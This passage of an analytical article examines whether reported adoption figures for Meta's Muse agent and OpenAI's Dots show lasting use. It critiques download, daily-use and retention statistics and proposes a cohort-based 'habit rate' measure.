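| Over 4 million | About 1 October | People who used Muse in any way in a week |
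| 10 million | Mid-October | Downloads in the United States in the first 40 days |
| Over 10 million | 21 October | People who had set up a Muse agent |
| About 25% | 21 October | Share of those people who use it on any given day |

The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reports the two weekly figures from internal data. Mendes (2026), in *Meta’s Muse app tops 10 million US downloads in 40 days*, reports the download data from the research firm Sensor Tower. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, presented the last two figures to investors in the company's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026).

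Muse's downloads are impressive, but they are weak evidence of regular use. Mendes notes that ChatGPT's app had only 3.7 million American downloads in its first 40 days. However, that app came out half a year after the website, when many people already used ChatGPT in a browser, and Meta advertised Muse heavily.

About 4 million people used Muse that week, but only about 3 million asked it for anything. Some of the others may have approved a useful suggestion, and some may only have opened a notification. This problem is specific to agents that act unprompted. Sending a message is a reasonable definition of use for an ordinary chatbot, but a company can raise an agent's count of active users by having it contact people more often.

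*Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that one-quarter of adopters use Muse daily, but Meta's 25% figure would be the same if every adopter used it about once every four days. The figure also combines newcomers with people who have had time to lose interest. If people signed up at an even rate over the 43 days, about 1.6 million of the 10 million would have joined in the last week. If seven in ten of these newcomers were active on a given day, they would make up 1.1 million of the 2.5 million daily users, and only about 16% of those who joined earlier would be active.

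Zuckerberg also told investors that retention seems to improve the longer the earliest adopters use Muse. This would happen even if nobody came to like it more. If 500 of 1,000 people quit in the first month and 100 of the remaining 500 quit in the second, monthly retention rises from 50% to 80% because the least interested people left first.

On the same call, Zuckerberg also said that Muse Wonder, Meta's new and more capable model, had improved engagement and retention, and that he expects further gains as the models improve. He gave no figures for the effect. An A/B test of Muse Wonder against the older model, with published two-month retention figures, would be among the best evidence on whether better models lead to more use.

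Shopping is Muse's most common use. More than a quarter of its users shop with it, and their average purchase is over $200. But a few expensive purchases can produce an average that high, and many people would try shopping once with a new agent. Second and third purchases would be better evidence that people keep using it to shop than the size of their first purchase.

Less is known about Dots. OpenAI opened them to its cheaper Plus plan on 2 December. The company says lower running costs made this possible, while *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) presents the move as a response to Meta. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a number of users. A future count could include employees who have never used their Dot, because Dots are switched on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise. The first subscribers to get Dots were paying for the most expensive individual plan, so their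 retention would be a poor guide to that of Plus subscribers.

To show a habit, a company would need to follow everyone who started in the same week and count only the tasks they gave the agent or approved. One reasonable measure is

habit rate = people who used the agent for a task in at least three of weeks 9 to 12 ÷ everyone who set it up in the launch week

The threshold of three weeks out of four is arbitrary, but it excludes people who come back once out of curiosity. It may be too strict for an agent that mostly watches bills and prices, since a useful one might need approval only once a month. A company could instead report how many people still had the agent connected to their accounts and had accepted at least one of its suggestions in the past two months.

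Meta will be able to calculate the habit rate for Muse's first users in the second week of December, and OpenAI will be able to do so for the first Plus subscribers with Dots at about the end of February. Muse's weeks 9 to 12 include Black Friday, when people shop more than usual with or without an agent, so Meta's figures for February would be better evidence than its first ones.
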